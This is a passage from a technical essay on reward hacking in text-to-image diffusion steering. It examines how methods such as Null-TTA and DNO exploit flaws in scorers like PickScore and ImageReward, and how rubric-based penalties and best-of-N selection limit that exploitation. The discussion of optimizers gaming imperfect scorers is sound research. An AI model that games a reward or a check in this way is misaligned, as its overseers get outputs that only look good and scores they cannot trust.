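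A meaningful change can still exploit a scorer. Words can describe saturated colours and dramatic light, and moving away from "dull" is an easy way to get them. The encoding is also less restrictive than the argument implies. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 it has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, more than three times as many as the latent, and most possible values don't correspond to any text. Null-TTA's average PickScore of 31.5 on the usual scale is above the 20 to 30 range that Eyring and colleagues give for most images, so PickScore may be extrapolating.

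Null-TTA also penalizes changes to the noise predictions and to φ. The penalty on the predictions is a proper KL divergence between denoising steps, so unlike MIRA's it can't become negative. But the program gradually reduces the weight of both penalties, and with the published settings the weight reaches zero after about 87 of the 100 steps. The last steps therefore have no penalty, although they are where it is easiest to add texture and colour that the scorer overrates.

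Changing φ can seriously degrade images. Kim and colleagues rewarded small JPEG files, estimating the gradient from random changes to φ. The average file shrank from 81 to 34 kilobytes, but the aesthetic score fell from 5.24 to 4.65 and ImageReward from 0.34 to −0.89. DNO compressed the images slightly more and did worse on every held-out scorer. Optimizing the encoding may therefore limit the damage from a bad objective, but it doesn't prevent it.

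### Penalizing known faults

The most direct remedy for a flawed scorer is to correct it. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a Bradley-Terry preference model with rubrics, which are explicit criteria for whether an image follows the prompt and has other desirable properties. The rubrics are meant to guard against reward hacking. For instance, a rubric could penalize garbled, unrequested lettering, or a photographic look when the user asked for a drawing.

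The paper reports that a simple weighted average of the two rewards works poorly and proposes a different way to combine them. One likely reason is that an average, like ReNO's sum, lets a gain in one score outweigh a loss in another. If garbled lettering lowers the total by one point but the style that comes with it raises the total by two, optimization will favor the image despite the lettering. Rejecting any image with garbled lettering would prevent this.

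These rubrics were designed for fine-tuning but could also be used for steering. A vision-language model's probability of answering "yes" is differentiable, as in ArtifactReward, so stepwise guidance or noise optimization could use its gradient. Each update would require a pass through a large model, and the optimization would start to move toward images that wrongly pass the check.

Best-of-N exploits a rubric's errors less than gradient-based optimization does, because it can use the rubric only to reject finished images. Suppose, as before, that 1% of images have a flaw that makes them outscore all others. If a rubric rejects 80% of the flawed images and no sound ones, the share of flawed images among the best-of-50 selections falls from 40% to about 10%. A gradient-based optimizer could instead keep changing a flawed image until the rubric no longer detected the flaw.
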